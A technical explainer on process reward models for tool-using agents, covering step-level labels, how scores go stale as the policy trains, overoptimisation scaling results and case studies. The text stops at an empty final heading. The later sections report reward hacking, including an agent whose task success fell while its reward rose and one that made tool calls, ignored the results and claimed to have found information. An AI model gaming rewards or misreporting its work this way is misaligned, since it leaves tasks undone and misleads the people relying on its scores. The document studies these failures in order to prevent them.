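# Process reward models for tool-using agents: keeping step-level rewards valid as the policy changes

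## What a process reward model scores in a tool-using agent

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a task, whereas an ordinary reward scores only the result. Researchers first built PRMs for mathematics, to find the line where a written solution goes wrong. They now also build them for agents, which are language models that call tools such as search engines, calculators or booking systems and use the results to decide what to do next. A developer can use the scores to pick the best of several possible tool calls while the agent is running, or as rewards to train the agent. Training is harder to get right because it changes the agent whose steps the PRM has to score.

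### One task, step by step

Suppose an agent is asked how many times taller the Burj Khalifa is than the Eiffel Tower. It searches for the height of the Burj Khalifa and gets 828 metres. It then searches for the height of the Eiffel Tower and gets a page with two figures, 300 metres for the original ironwork and 330 metres for the tower with its present antennas. It picks the wrong figure, uses a calculator to divide 828 by 300, and answers 2.76 instead of about 2.5.

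*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) describes such a task as a decision process in which each step is one turn. The state s is everything the agent has seen and done so far, including the question, the earlier calls and their results. The action a is the model's next output, which consists of its reasoning followed by a tool call or message. The environment then returns a result, which joins the history to form the next state. The policy π(a | s), here the language model itself, gives each possible action a probability in each state. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the question to the final answer. The rollout above has four steps: two searches, a calculation and an answer.

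The outcome reward is a single score for the final result, given at the end of a rollout. Here it is 0 for all four steps. Both searches were sensible, and the agent went wrong only when it picked a figure from the second page, but a training method that uses only the final score will make all four steps less likely. These errors would average out over many rollouts, since sensible searches turn up more often in successes than in failures, but the number of rollouts needed is a problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of this credit-assignment problem, cites a software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) per rollout, with only one success-or-failure score for each rollout.

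Rollouts normally mix good and bad steps. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps from 1,000 rollouts on four sets of tool-using tasks. Depending on the task set, 25.5% to 64.3% of the steps in failed rollouts were correct, and 3.8% to 14.0% of the steps in successful rollouts were incorrect. The annotators also marked down later steps that depended on an earlier mistake, so the share of good steps in failed rollouts is, if anything, an undercount. *TACO* (2026) also links outcome-only training to excessive tool calls, since the reward doesn't show whether a given call helped.

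### What the number stands for

A PRM puts a number on each step, but PRMs differ in what the number means. In mathematics it often stands for correctness, that is, whether a line follows from the lines before it. For agents it more often stands for the chance of eventual success:

Q^π(s, a) = the expected outcome reward if the agent takes action a in state s and policy π carries on from there.

With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, Q is simply a probability. Choudhury defines an agent's PRM this way, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) does the same for steps of reasoning. Averaging Q over the actions the policy might take in s gives the value of the state, V^π(s), and the difference between the two is the advantage:

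A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s).

The advantage A^π measures how much better an action is than the average action of policy π in the same situation, so it depends on the policy. For example, a search is worth more to an agent that reads pages carefully than to one that takes the first number it finds. A score learned from one policy can therefore go out of date once training changes the policy.

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM* (Choudhury's method has the same name), argue that a PRM for agents needs to predict both the chance of success and the change in that chance from one step to the next, and they train theirs to do so. Their example is a web agent that must log in before it can post a comment. Opening the login page takes the agent away from the page it wants, but the task cannot succeed without that step.

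### Where the labels come from

A learned PRM needs labelled example steps, and the first labels came from human annotators. PRM800K, the best-known set, holds about 800,000 labelled steps from 75,000 mathematical solutions, by Fan and colleagues' count. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) rate human-labelled data as high in fidelity but costly and limited in scale. Annotators also sometimes disagree. Fan and colleagues trained and tested the annotators for their tool-using rollouts, gave them the official solutions, and had two of them label every rollout. The two still disagreed on about one step in nine before discussing their labels.

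A cheaper source of labels is a judge model, a strong language model prompted with instructions for marking the steps. Fan and colleagues found that labels from DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet matched the final human labels on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps. The annotators were shown the models' labels as a reference, which would tend to raise agreement.

Monte Carlo estimation needs no opinion about the step at all. Stop the rollout after a step, let the policy finish the task from there several times, and count the successes. Suppose that eight continuations from each point in the tower example gave these (invented) counts:

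| Continue from | Successes out of 8 | Estimated chance of success | Change made by the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| the question alone | 5 | 0.625 | |
| after the Burj Khalifa search | 6 | 0.75 | +0.125 |
| after the Eiffel Tower search | 6 | 0.75 | 0 |
| after the calculation 828 ÷ 300 | 1 | 0.125 | −0.625 |

The last column estimates each step's advantage, provided the tools' results didn't depend on luck. The calculation stands out. The searches have low estimated advantages, as they should, because the policy would nearly always have made them anyway. But eight continuations give only a rough estimate. The standard error of an estimate p from n continuations is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.75 × 0.25 / 8) ≈ 0.15, so the +0.125 for the first search is well within the noise. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 75 continuations from that point alone.

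The rule for turning counts into labels also matters a lot. Xi and colleagues describe a common rule that gives a step a 1 if any continuation succeeds and a 0 otherwise. That rule would give the bad calculation a 1, the same as a good search, because the agent noticed the mistake in one continuation out of eight. Choudhury uses the average instead. He also avoids restarts by running the policy many times on the same task and pooling the rollouts that pass through the same state and action.

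According to *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), the developers of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM found noise in both kinds of automatic labels, Monte Carlo and judge, and proposed a hybrid method to reduce it. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), a PRM that corrected its labels during training had an average F1 up to 27 percentage points higher than PRMs trained on the uncorrected labels. Average F1 is a standard measure of how well a PRM tells right steps from wrong ones.

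### A PRM built for tool calls

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, used DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, to label tool calls. DeepSeek-R1 first answered questions with a search engine, then judged every call in the finished rollouts. It gave each call a 1 or 0 for necessity (whether the call made real progress) and a 1 or 0 for quality (whether the query or parameters were sound). The call's label is the product of the two marks. By these criteria, the tower searches would each get 1 × 1 = 1, and the calculation would get 1 × 0 = 0 because the agent needed to divide but used the wrong divisor. The team then used 10,000 labelled rollouts to train a 3-billion-parameter model, the Tool-call Reward Model (TRM), to output the probability that a call's label is 1.

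The TRM gives its score after the tool returns its output. The judge that made the labels saw the whole rollout, including the final answer, so the labels reflect some information from later steps that the TRM doesn't have. Human annotators checked 100 rollouts and put the labels' accuracy at 89% on each criterion; a panel of three models put it at 86% for necessity and 75% for quality. These figures are not comparable with the 67–72% from Fan and colleagues, whose judges chose among three labels on a wider range of often longer tasks.

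In tests by Ma and colleagues, the step reward improved accuracy only when it combined both marks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter agent with different rewards and averaged its accuracy over seven sets of questions. Outcome reward alone gave 32.75%. Adding a reward for quality alone gave 31.07%, with nearly four searches per question, and adding one for necessity alone gave 32.29%, with 2.8 searches. Adding the product of the two gave 34.93%, with 2.75 searches. Labels in Choudhury's style, based on whether a call can eventually lead to a correct answer, gave 31.86%, so three plausible step rewards did slightly worse than none. The comparison covers one small model and comes from the TRM's own developers.

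### Choosing actions, and training on the scores

The usual method at run time is best-of-N, which samples N candidates from the policy, scores each with the PRM and keeps the highest-scoring one. Choudhury does this at every turn, with N = 16, in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. This raised the success rate from 73.9% to 84.3% for a policy after one round of training, but only from 64.9% to 67.9% for the starting policy. Ma and colleagues choose among complete rollouts, multiplying the scores within each one. With five candidates, accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts, rose from 24.5% to 32.9%; perfect selection would have given 37.5%. Choudhury's PRM scores an action before the agent carries it out, so it can prevent a bad call, while Ma and colleagues' TRM can only compare calls the agent has already made.

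Unlike best-of-N, training changes the policy, most often through a policy-gradient method. The current policy produces a batch of rollouts, and the method calculates an advantage for each action. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative one less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A PRM's scores are used to calculate the advantage, so the bad calculation can receive a negative value without lowering the values for the searches. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method behind the 34.93% above, a second network estimates V(s) as the baseline, and a clipping rule discourages any single update from moving the probabilities far.

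Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 in their work on the DeepSeekMath model, does without the second network. It runs the policy several times on the same task and compares the results:

advantage of a rollout = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If one of four attempts at the tower question succeeds, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Every token in a failed attempt then gets the same −0.58, even the tokens in good searches. To add step scores, Ma and colleagues normalise them separately for each turn, comparing first calls across attempts, then second calls, and so on. They multiply the result by a process weight, α, of 0.01 and combine it with the outcome term. Although this method scores every call, average accuracy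 rose only modestly, from 42.33% to 43.49% for a 3-billion-parameter agent and from 46.90% to 48.62% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of actions in the same state, raising the probability of the action judged better relative to the other. In online DPO, the pairs come from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset. Choudhury trains agents with online DPO and uses the PRM to judge each pair, so training depends only on which action scores higher, not by how much.

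These methods usually include a KL penalty, which lowers the policy's training objective in proportion to its Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference policy. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the reference is evenly split between two actions and the new policy chooses one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37, and the penalty is 0.37β, where β is a coefficient. Choudhury trains in rounds and uses the previous round's policy as the reference, because the PRM learned from that policy's rollouts and may misjudge steps far from them.

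### How tool use differs from mathematics

Most of what researchers know about PRMs comes from mathematics, where the next state is just the text so far plus a new line. A tool call, by contrast, can time out, hit a rate limit or return a page that has changed since yesterday. The same action in the same state can therefore lead to different results, so a Monte Carlo count reflects both the quality of the call and chance. Restarting is also harder, because feeding the transcript back to the model does not restore a database or a browser session. Zhang gives a small proof that when a relevant part of the environment is hidden, the text, actions and rewards together may not be enough to determine even whether a step helped or hurt.

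Tool calls also change the agent's environment. A wrong line in a mathematical derivation can be discarded, but an agent's wrong step may already have sent an email or deleted a file, as Fan and colleagues point out. Other mistakes are easy to undo. Xi and colleagues note that a web agent that clicks the wrong button can often press "back" and lose almost nothing. A reward based on the label "incorrect" will treat both kinds of mistake alike.

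Some steps can hardly be called correct or incorrect when the agent takes them, such as listing the files in a folder to see what is there. Fan and colleagues give these exploratory steps a neutral label. If a PRM has only two labels, it has to mark them as correct or incorrect, so the agent learns either to explore for no purpose or to skip exploring.

Finally, agents can take only a limited number of actions. Choudhury stops an agent after 30, and Ma and colleagues allow five searches or three runs of code. A redundant search does little harm early on, but an identical one can make the agent fail the task if it uses up the last permitted call. One of Ma and colleagues' agents, trained without the TRM, had to say whether two airports, one in Pennsylvania and one in Puerto Rico, were in the same country. It had both locations after two searches, ran two more that were nearly identical to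 each other, and answered "Tasman Sea". Marking whether each call was necessary catches this kind of waste in short rollouts. Ma and colleagues kept their rollouts short partly to limit the judge's bias, and they list reliable scoring of very long rollouts as an unsolved problem.

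## Why a step score stops being right

Suppose a developer trains a PRM on rollouts from the current agent and finds it accurate on held-out steps. The developer then freezes the PRM and trains the agent against its scores. As training proceeds, the scores become less accurate, a problem called staleness. The term covers three separate faults. The quantity the PRM was trained to predict can change. The agent can drift towards steps that were rare in the PRM's training data. Training also makes the agent take the steps that the PRM over-rates more often, so small errors grow.

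The faults usually occur together, but fixing one may not fix the others. Choudhury, for instance, lists two causes of reward hacking (raising the measured reward without doing the task better): a policy that drifts too far from the PRM's training data, and a PRM trained on too few rollouts. His PRM also has a moving target, because it predicts success under the previous policy, but he does not list this as a cause.

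### The target moves

Suppose an agent can answer a factual question either by searching or from memory. It reads search results badly, so searching leads to a right answer 30% of the time and memory 40%. A PRM that exactly predicts success under this policy, Q^π(s, a), gives searching 0.3 and memory 0.4. With more training, the agent learns to read the results, and searching now succeeds 80% of the time. The frozen PRM still gives 0.3 and 0.4, so it ranks the worse action first.

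These values were correct when the PRM learned them. The search call is the same as before, but the agent now makes better use of the page it returns. A larger PRM or cleaner labels would only have made the 0.3 estimate more precise. If the agent chooses each action half the time, the true advantage of searching has gone from 0.30 − 0.35 = −0.05 to 0.80 − 0.60 = +0.20, while the frozen PRM still implies −0.05. The old score can also slow the agent's improvement at reading results, because an agent that searches less gets less practice.

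Scores for early steps are the most likely to go out of date as the policy changes, because more turns follow them. In a 64-turn rollout, the value of the first call depends on the 63 turns after it, and an improvement in any of them can make its score out of date. Later behaviour cannot change the value of the final answer, because nothing follows it.

### Steps the PRM has hardly seen

A PRM learns from the steps an earlier policy took. Suppose that policy produced 10,000 rollouts of four steps each, giving 40,000 labelled steps. If one step in 2,000 was of a certain kind, the training data contains 20 examples of it, and a success rate near 50% estimated from 20 examples has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. If the policy later takes that kind of step a third of the time, a third of its training signal depends on those 20 examples and on how the PRM generalises from similar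 steps.

A reward model can generalise badly to answers unlike those in its training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a reward model trained only on cases where the longer answer is better. The model learns to score longer answers higher, and this rule fails once the policy writes answers longer than any in the data. The paper classes this as "extremal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

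Tool use makes the problem worse because a new kind of step leads to new states. An agent that starts opening PDF files will fill its history with their text, and the PRM must then score even ordinary searches and calculations in a context that was not in its training data. Unfamiliarity alone makes some scores too high and others too low, and it would do so even if the agent picked its new steps at random.

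### Training selects for the errors

Take a step whose true value is 0.2 and which the PRM scores at 0.9. Let every other step be worth 0.5 and have a score of 0.5. The effect of this one error depends on how often the policy takes the step:

| Share of the over-rated step | Mean score | Mean true value | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.504 | 0.497 | 0.007 |
| 60% | 0.740 | 0.320 | 0.420 |

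On a validation set drawn from the old policy, the mean error would be 0.007, which any developer would accept. The PRM's parameters are the same in both rows and only the policy has changed, but by the second row the score has risen by almost half while the real value has fallen by more than a third.

Moving from the first row to the second doesn't take much. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, use a standard result for training with a KL penalty. If training runs to its optimum, the probability of each step is

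π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp(r(s, a)/β) / Z,

where π_ref is the reference policy, r is the PRM's score, β is the coefficient of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The score sits in the exponent. With β = 0.08, the over-rated step's lead of 0.4 over its rivals multiplies its odds by e⁵ ≈ 148, which takes it from 1% to 60%. With β = 0.04 it would reach 99.6%.

An error of the same size in the other direction behaves differently. A step worth 0.9 with a score of 0.2 becomes rarer, and its contribution to the mean error fades. The agent loses a good option, but the loss doesn't grow. Agrawal and colleagues prove a version of this asymmetry for best-of-N selection. Let a share p of the candidates be good, and let the PRM mark each candidate simply as good or bad, accepting a share f of the bad ones. If it accepts every good candidate, then as N grows the chance of picking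 a good one approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.3 and f = 0.2, the limit is 68%, no matter how many candidates the agent samples. Rejecting good candidates, by contrast, only forces the agent to sample more candidates.

PRMs often lean towards approving wrong steps, which is the more harmful bias. On PRMBench, a test of judging reasoning steps, Agrawal and colleagues report that Qwen-PRM-7B recognised 95% of the correct steps but only 31% of the wrong ones. They trace the bias partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73% of the steps are correct although only 14% of the complete solutions are, so a model can do well on it by approving most steps. If 30% of candidates were good, a yes-or-no judge with Qwen-PRM-7B's error rates would pick a good one at most 37% of the time, however many candidates it had, compared with 30% for a random pick. A real PRM would probably do better, because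 its graded scores can separate steps that a yes-or-no judge would treat alike. Some PRMs have the opposite bias. GenPRM-7B recognised 74% of the wrong steps but only 52% of the correct ones.

Selection needs no drift at all. Best-of-N leaves the policy alone and still picks out over-rated candidates. Nor does the over-rated step have to be unfamiliar, since random noise in the scores is enough to make the winner's score too high on average. Noise of the mildest kind does limited harm, however. Gao and colleagues work through the case in which the score equals the true value plus independent noise, both normally distributed. A rise in the score then brings a rise in true value smaller by the factor

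Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, each point gained on the score adds half a point of true value. The true value then rises more slowly than the score but never falls. If the true value does fall, as it did in Choudhury's household tasks after enough training, the errors must be of a worse kind, such as a step that scores well above average but has a true value well below average.

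### What exact old scores still permit

None of this means that a PRM is useless once the policy has changed. The performance difference lemma says how much an old policy's advantages reveal about a new policy. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) names Kakade and Langford's work of 2002 as one of its first sources, and *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) calls it the backbone of several training methods, PPO among them. Let J(π) be the average outcome reward of policy π. For an old policy π and any new policy π′, on tasks with a limited number of steps T,

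J(π′) − J(π) = E_π′ [A^π(s₁, a₁) + A^π(s₂, a₂) + … + A^π(s_T, a_T)].

The old policy's advantages are averaged over the new policy's rollouts. The proof is to add up how much each step in a rollout changes the old policy's chance of success. The intermediate values cancel, leaving the final outcome minus the starting chance. In the tower example, the four changes are +0.125, 0, −0.625 and, for the wrong answer, −0.125. They add up to −0.625, which is the outcome of 0 minus the starting chance of 0.625.

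So if the old advantages are exact, and positive on average over the steps that the new policy takes in the states it visits, the new policy is better than the old one. This guarantee covers only the comparison with the old policy. In the search example, suppose that reading a results page carefully leads to success 80% of the time and skimming it 20%, and that the old agent reads carefully one time in six. That gives the 30% success rate for searching, and an agent that searches half the time has J = 0.35. If it switches to answering from memory every time, J rises by the predicted 0.05 to 0.40.

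Now suppose outcome rewards have already taught the agent to read carefully, while it still searches half the time. Its success rate is 0.60. The frozen scores still favour memory, and training on them lowers the rate to 0.40. The lemma holds, since 0.40 is better than the 0.35 of the policy the PRM learned from, but the agent has lost a third of its successes. Improving on the 0.60 policy requires advantages computed for that policy.

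Whether an out-of-date PRM misleads the agent depends on how the training method uses its scores. If the method credits a step only with its own old advantage, searching scores lower than memory, −0.05 against +0.05. If it also credits the step with the old advantages of the steps that follow, searching and then reading carefully scores −0.05 + 0.50 = +0.45, and the agent finds the better strategy. This works because, by the lemma, the sum of old advantages over a whole rollout differs from the true objective only by the constant J(π).

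That escape depends on exact scores. With estimated scores, the predicted gain is off by the PRM's errors, averaged over the steps the new policy takes and summed over the rollout. A mean error of 0.007 per step adds up to about 0.45 over 64 turns if the errors all have the same sign. Because the average is over the new policy's steps, it includes the errors caused by unfamiliarity and selection. The direction of the error matters here too. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* extends the lemma to estimated values and obtains a lower bound on (approximately) the improvement, under a condition that keeps the estimate from exceeding the true value anywhere and so rules out over-rated steps.

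Re-estimating the values for each new policy from the old rollouts may not solve the problem. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) tested this on simulated robots, with policies that learned from a fixed dataset and ran no new trials. One method estimated Q once, for the policy that had collected the data, and improved the policy once. The others alternated between improving the policy and re-estimating Q from the same data. On data from a middling controller for a one-legged hopper, the single improvement scored 83.3 and the repeated methods scored 53.0 and 54.2.

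Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute this to two problems. The old data contain little information about the new policy, and each round of optimisation exploits errors in the estimates, which carry over to the next round and grow. The repeated methods did score higher when the data came from random movements and so covered many actions (13.7 and 16.3 against 6.9 for a simulated running robot). These experiments used small networks that control joints, which are very different from language models. Still, re-estimating without fresh rollouts accounts for the changing policy in principle, but gives the other two problems more chances to distort the estimates.

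### What a score could estimate instead

A developer can also choose a different target, and the natural choice is success under the current policy. This target changes with the policy by definition, so existing labels become outdated and the developer needs new rollouts. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal et al., 2024) also points out that a policy's own exact advantage adds nothing to the outcome reward. A policy-gradient method already weights each step by Q^π, and subtracting the state's value V^π doesn't change the average update. Adding α·A^π therefore multiplies the average update by 1 + α without changing its direction. A good PRM of this type can still provide a less noisy estimate from a limited number of rollouts.

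Setlur and colleagues propose scoring each step by A^μ, the change it makes in the chance that a separate policy μ, the prover, will succeed. Training weights the step by Q^π + α·A^μ, where Q^π is the agent's own chance of success after the step. The method uses the change because Q^μ, the prover's chance of success after the step, also depends on how promising the state was before it. If the agent merely restates the question, a strong prover will probably still succeed from there, so the restatement gets a high Q^μ but an A^μ of zero.

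The prover must suit the policy. A very strong one succeeds from anywhere and a very weak one from nowhere, and in both cases A^μ is close to zero on most steps. The effect is easy to see with a prover that makes K attempts and succeeds if any of them does. Suppose the policy itself succeeds 10% of the time after a good step and 2% after a poor one. The prover's success rate after each is 1 − (1 − q)^K, with q equal to 0.10 or 0.02:

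| Attempts K | After the good step | After the poor step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Their experiments tested Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters on mathematics. Provers with K above 1 but not too large worked best, and a prover weaker than the policy could still help. Training with such scores needed only a fifth to a sixth as much data as training with outcome reward alone to reach a given accuracy, and final accuracy was more than 6% higher. Earlier PRMs with automatic labels had gained 1–2%.

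A fixed prover's success rates don't change when the agent's do, so this target doesn't move. A frozen PRM trained on the old policy is also a fixed-prover PRM, with the old policy as the prover, and its score of 0.3 for searching is still correct for that policy. But in either case, the scores can become less useful as the agent changes. If the prover can't read search results, searches will keep getting low scores even after the agent has learned to use them.

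If each step were scored by the best possible policy's chance of success after it, searching would score at least 0.8 from the beginning. That score depends only on the task and the tools, so training the agent cannot change it. But nobody has such a policy to collect labels from, and a strong model used in its place would have the same weakness as the strong prover, which is that it can recover from almost any mistake.

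Finally, a step score can measure whether the step itself is correct. Whether 300 is the right divisor in 828 ÷ 300 doesn't depend on which model continues from there. Setlur and colleagues argue against rewarding correctness, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to find an answer. With agents, some labels that sound objective also depend on what the agent knows. A search that was necessary when Ma and colleagues' judge labelled it becomes unnecessary once the agent knows the fact.

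| What the score estimates | Searching, before and after the agent learns to read | Does the target age? |
|---|---|---|
| Success under the old policy | 0.3, 0.3 | Yes, when later behaviour changes |
| Success under the current policy | 0.3, 0.8 | No, but its labels do |
| Success under a fixed prover that reads well | 0.8, 0.8 | No, but the prover can cease to suit the policy |
| Success under the best policy | at least 0.8, both times | Only if the task or tools change |
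| Correctness of the step | the same mark, both times | No, if the mark ignores what the agent knows |

Using a target that doesn't change with the policy, such as whether a step is correct, removes only one of the three faults. A PRM that scores correctness still has to score steps unlike those in its training data, and training the policy against it still favors the incorrect steps that it scores highly.

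### Over-optimisation curves, with and without retraining

The best measurements of those two remaining faults come from reward models that score whole answers. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which by definition gave the true reward. They trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences between pairs of answers, and optimised a policy against a proxy while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found

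R(d) = d(α − β·d) for best-of-N, and

R(d) = d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy (this β has nothing to do with the KL penalty). The best-of-N formula passed a fair test. They chose it from data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. For reinforcement learning the formula puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and at e times that distance the whole gain is gone. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, and so fell off later. More training data helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were little better than chance.

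*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO that train no separate reward model, so dropping that model does not prevent overoptimisation. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied how much a policy can gain from a given amount of data. In its model, the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Beyond K ≈ log M, further optimisation brings no gain and may do harm. Ten times as much data raises this limit on K by only log 10 ≈ 2.3, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by about 40%.

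The formula fit the experiments well, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99, though for the smallest proxies a plain log M fit just as well. The experiments reweighted or selected answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy, and every comparison came from that same model. The formula therefore describes a frozen reward model, and it suggests that collecting ever more data from the starting policy is a poor way to keep a reward model valid.

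Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the effect of retraining the reward model on the new policy's answers. If the developer splits the distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final score rises by β·d·log k, provided that α and β stay the same and distances add up across rounds. Four rounds add 1.39β·d and eight add 2.08β·d. The assumptions about α, β and distance are generous, because they require every new reward model to be as good as the first.

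Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds of retraining in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 and 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion. Retraining helped a great deal. With the first reward model, the gold score fell below zero past a KL divergence of about 200. In the fourth round it stayed positive, provided each round had restarted from the original policy. But the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained under every design they tried.

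The worst results came from the arrangement closest to Gao and colleagues' formula, in which each round continues from the previous round's policy. The policy over-optimised early and never recovered, and its mean gold score did not exceed zero in the third and fourth rounds. Although a new reward model scores answers correctly, the policy has already narrowed its behaviour and may rarely produce the better answers that would score well.

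Wolf and colleagues did best by training each reward model on the pooled data from all rounds. Their gold model never changed, so a label from the first round was still true in the fourth. None of the other experiments on these curves has a target that changes either. But labels for Q^π go out of date as the policy changes, so pooling needs care with a PRM. In the search example, a PRM trained on four old batches with a value of 0.3 and one new batch with 0.8 would learn the average, 0.4, and rate searching no higher than answering from memory.

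## How policies have exploited fixed step scores

Those curves come from reward models that score whole answers. For PRMs, the evidence is mostly single training runs that went wrong, many of them in mathematics. Reward hacking is easy to see in these runs, but its cause is harder to establish. The PRM may have become stale, or it may have been just as wrong when its training ended. In several cases the PRM's scores were sensible, and the formula that turned them into a reward caused the problem.

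### Household tasks: success falls while the score rises

The clearest example with an agent comes from Choudhury's experiments on household tasks in ALFWorld. Both the policy and the PRM were 3-billion-parameter Llama models, and the PRM was trained on 10,000 rollouts. Under online DPO, the agent's success rate rose to 82%, then fell to 70% after training step 400, while the PRM's average score on validation data kept rising. Choudhury did not describe what the agent was doing by the end of training, so it is unclear which steps the PRM over-rated.

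He also trained several PRMs on separate parts of the data, to see whether an ensemble could reveal the problem without measuring success. All their scores kept rising, so the error was probably not a quirk of one PRM's sample. The data all came from the same policy, so the PRMs would tend to share the same gaps.

The two ALFWorld test sets hold 139 and 134 games, so a fall of 12 points has a standard error of about 5 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though this is a single run. In another run with 10,000 rollouts, success fell from 64% to 32% but then climbed back, which Choudhury attributes to noise in the PRM. The agent recovered under the same frozen PRM, so the scores must still have been of some use.

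He then changed the PRM's target from Q^π to

0.5·Q^π + 0.5·A^μ,

where μ is a separate reference policy with a success rate of 65%, whose values he had estimated from 70,000 rollouts. Success now rose steadily for 700 steps and reached 82%. This PRM was frozen too, so the instability in the earlier run seems to have come from poor estimates, not from the PRM's age.

It is less clear whether drift caused the fall from 82% to 70%. Choudhury says he controlled for drift when comparing PRMs trained on 10,000 and 70,000 rollouts, but he does not explain how, and he shows the process reward only for the PRM with less data. Even a full comparison would not separate the effects of drift and noise, because another 60,000 rollouts from the old policy would contain more examples of its rare steps and so reduce the harm from drift as well as the noise.

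Another of Choudhury's results suggests that unfamiliar states are not always harmful. In his main experiment, the first round of training levelled off at 73.9%, and he attributes such plateaus to a policy exploiting the PRM outside its training data. But when he took half of the training states from a stronger expert's rollouts, the same starting policy and PRM reached 82%, although the PRM had learned only from the starting policy. Prompting the agent to explore different strategies during training raised the figure to 84%. Evidently the PRM could support more than 73.9%, but the agent had not been trying the actions needed to exceed it.

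An experiment that isolates staleness would stop the run at step 400, just before the fall, and continue from that checkpoint with four PRMs of the same size. Each would learn from the same number of rollouts:

| PRM used after step 400 | If success stops falling here, but not in the rows above |
|---|---|
| The original PRM | The fall was chance |
| A new PRM, from new rollouts of the original policy | The policy had exploited errors peculiar to the first PRM |
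| A PRM trained on the step-400 policy's steps, with the original policy's chances of success as labels | The steps had become unfamiliar |
| A PRM trained on the same steps, with the step-400 policy's own chances of success as labels | The target had moved |

Each row changes one thing from the row above. Only the last two rows would point to staleness. If success falls in all four, the PRM needs more data or a larger model. Since the two runs with 10,000 rollouts differed so much, each row would need several runs.

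### Calling tools without using the results

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, describe a failure they call tool-call hacking, in which an agent makes well-formed tool calls but does not rely on the results. They retrained DeepResearcher, an agent that answers questions using the web, with three tools: a web search, a browser, and a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts). The reward was a weighted sum of scores for correct format and the final answer.

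The agent came to use web search almost exclusively. In a sample of 1,000 rollouts from each test set, 94.6% of its calls went to web search and 3.2% to the browser, which it needed to read the pages it had found. To test whether the agent used the results, Ma, Huang and colleagues replaced the text of a tool's response with the word "content". The agent still wrote that it had found the information and went on to the next point. They report that this happened consistently, but they print one example and give no rate.

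This agent had no PRM, so there were no PRM scores to go stale. Its reward never depended on whether it used a result, a fault present from the first step of training. A PRM can have the same fault. The Tool-call Reward Model, for instance, scores a call before the agent's next turn, so the call's score would not fall if the agent then ignored the result.

To fix this, the team added process rewards that are rule-based rather than learned. After each result, the agent must state whether it was helpful and cite the passages it relied on. It gets +1 if the statement is consistent and the citations exist, and −1 otherwise. An agent could satisfy that rule without reading anything, so a second reward depends on whether the cited text affects the statement. The training program swaps the cited text for something unrelated and measures how far the agent's probability of saying "helpful" falls.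 The reward is the size of the drop, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7. When the agent has said "unhelpful", the program inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise in the same probability.

An agent trained with these rewards and a third for answers that agree with the cited evidence reached 67.2% accuracy on HotpotQA, according to a judge model, and 78.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA, another set of questions that need several facts. The retrained DeepResearcher got 61.7% and 67.4%. Adding a useless tool also hurt the new agent less. On a set of biomedical questions, its accuracy fell from 45.6% to 43.9%, while that of the original two-tool DeepResearcher fell from 38.9% to 31.8%.

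Unlike the other agent, the new one was first trained on rollouts written by GPT-5. This initial training alone can't explain the gap, because a version without the reinforcement learning reached only 45.5% and 41.9% on the first two sets. Some hacking is still possible under the swap test, because the test checks the agent's statement about the evidence but not the reasoning that follows.

### Planning without solving

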